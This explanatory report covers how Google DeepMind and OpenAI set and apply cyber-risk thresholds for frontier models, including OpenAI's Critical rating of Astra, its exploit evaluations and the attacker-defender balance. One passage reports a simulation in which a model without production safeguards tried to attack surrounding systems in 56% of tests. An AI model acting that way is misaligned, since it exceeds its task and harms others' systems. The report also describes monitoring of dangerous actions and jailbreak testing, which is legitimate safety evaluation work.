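Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" below the full threshold, which should give warning if a model might reach the full one before the next assessment. The faster models improve, the larger the margin between the two thresholds needs to be. At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of cyber task that models can complete would grow by a factor of about 2.4 in six months, so a company that assessed its models twice a year would need a margin at least that large.

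Part of the evidence comes from the bottleneck work by Rodriguez and colleagues. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of developers' testing, lists their benchmark among the tests of uplift. The benchmark has eight challenges covering scouting, making tools, using tools and staying hidden. Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold. The more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached it, but Google judged that it still fell short of the full threshold, according to the passage quoted in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

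Google DeepMind can still release a model that crosses the full threshold if it considers the remaining risk acceptable. For cyber and other kinds of misuse, the company may take into account what other public models can do. If a rival's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google's own release probably adds little risk. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every developer uses it, the "boiling frog" problem returns. The fixed baseline in the definition would show that total risk was growing, but each developer could still justify its own release by comparing it with rivals' models.

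Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has one chapter on the model's cyber capability and another on how well its safeguards covered prohibited requests and resisted jailbreaks. Readers can therefore tell whether a reassuring conclusion depends on a weak model or on strong safeguards.

The company still makes the final judgement. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the April 2026 version an improvement overall, but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. This criticism matters more for a threshold based on "severe scale" than for a fixed test score, because two careful teams could interpret the same results differently.

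### How OpenAI came to call Astra Critical

Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's models scored 27% on capture-the-flag challenges in August 2025 and 76% in November. OpenAI then began planning as though every new model could reach its High level for cybersecurity. In February 2026, it deployed the first model it treated as High.

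OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI paused any internal work with the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Acting on a risk that hasn't been ruled out puts the burden of proof on those who think the model is safe. It also takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring for dangerous actions uses about 20% as much as the monitored models do.

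By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra met the threshold, and it released the model two days later with additional safeguards. It had already dropped the capture-the-flag and CVE-Bench tests that it used for the High level, because models now scored too well on them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a replacement for ExploitBench that uses 20 serious, more recently disclosed browser flaws. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used two previously unknown flaws.

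The most persuasive evidence came from two long tests on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code, ordinary research tools and up to 64 helper agents. They supervised for safety but offered no ideas. Astra built a working attack on a browser in 29 hours. The experts then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official release, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that version. It succeeded after another 12 hours. In the other test, Astra took over a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

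Outside testing produced more mixed results. OpenAI reports that on Irregular's test of attacks on real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra solved none of the seven hardest. It completed nine of Irregular's ten longer scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 59%.

The first of OpenAI's two criteria for Critical refers to "many" hardened systems. A browser and an operating system are only two, although they are among the hardest targets in common use, and Irregular's successes included phones and cloud databases. The rating was therefore a reasonable judgement in September, but it could not be derived from the test results alone. AISI's December results on Zero Energy strengthened the case under the second criterion.

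Because reaching the threshold doesn't establish how much harm to expect, OpenAI considers three scenarios: an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in to the international financial system that costs billions of dollars. For each, the company assesses whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, money or effort an attacker would need. It keeps its full report on the safeguards private, partly because the details could help attackers, so outsiders can't check how it weighed the scenarios.

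OpenAI also considers harm that nobody intended. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards tried to attack surrounding systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. The SaferAI formula leaves out this kind of harm because it starts from a number of attackers. A model that included it would have to start from the number of tasks people give to agents.

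### The same tools on both sides

All these estimates depend on what defenders do with the same models. Optimists argue that a model that can find a flaw can also help fix it. After its tests, OpenAI had Astra write reports and patches for the flaws it had found, and passed the findings to the software's maintainers. In another test, on software similar to what OpenAI uses internally, Astra broke 10 of 22 targets, which showed the company where to strengthen its defences.

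Defenders also have some advantages: they have the source code, they can search without hiding, and developers can give them new models first. *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google did this with a model in October 2026. A head start gives defenders time to search repeatedly, which finds more flaws. In the Linux case from 2025, OpenAI's o3 found a serious flaw in 8 runs out of 100. At that rate, a defender who ran it 50 times before attackers began looking would have about a 98% chance of finding the flaw.

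The pessimistic argument is that defenders must also patch the flaws they find, and that patching helps little until it is nearly complete. OpenAI promptly told the maintainers of the products that Astra broke, but it withheld the products' names because some systems might remain unpatched. An attacker also needs only one way in. If a company has 1,000 flaws and fixes 99% of them, ten remain. If an attacker has an independent 20% chance of finding and exploiting each one, the chance that at least one works is 89%. If the company fixes 99.9%, one flaw remains and the chance falls to 20%.

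Once the attacker is inside, the advantage can pass to the defender, who may need to notice only one of the attacker's mistakes. This helps only organisations that have someone watching and ready to respond.

Google DeepMind relies partly on the optimistic argument when deciding how well to protect its models from theft. It accepts that states with large resources might want a model that greatly assists cyberattacks, but it recommends a security level designed to stop insiders and well-resourced groups other than states. It argues that automated defence and social adaptation could limit the damage, and that stronger security would slow innovation. The weakness in this reasoning is that a thief could use a stolen model the same day, while owners of vulnerable equipment may take months to update it.

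Whether attackers or defenders gain more will probably depend on the kind of system. Browsers update themselves within days and have large security teams, so a model that finds their flaws early may well leave users safer. Hospital equipment, factory controllers and old office servers can go unpatched for years, so a flaw that AI finds in them is mainly useful to an attacker. A risk estimate that uses one average patching speed for all these systems would overstate the danger to browsers and understate it for the rest.
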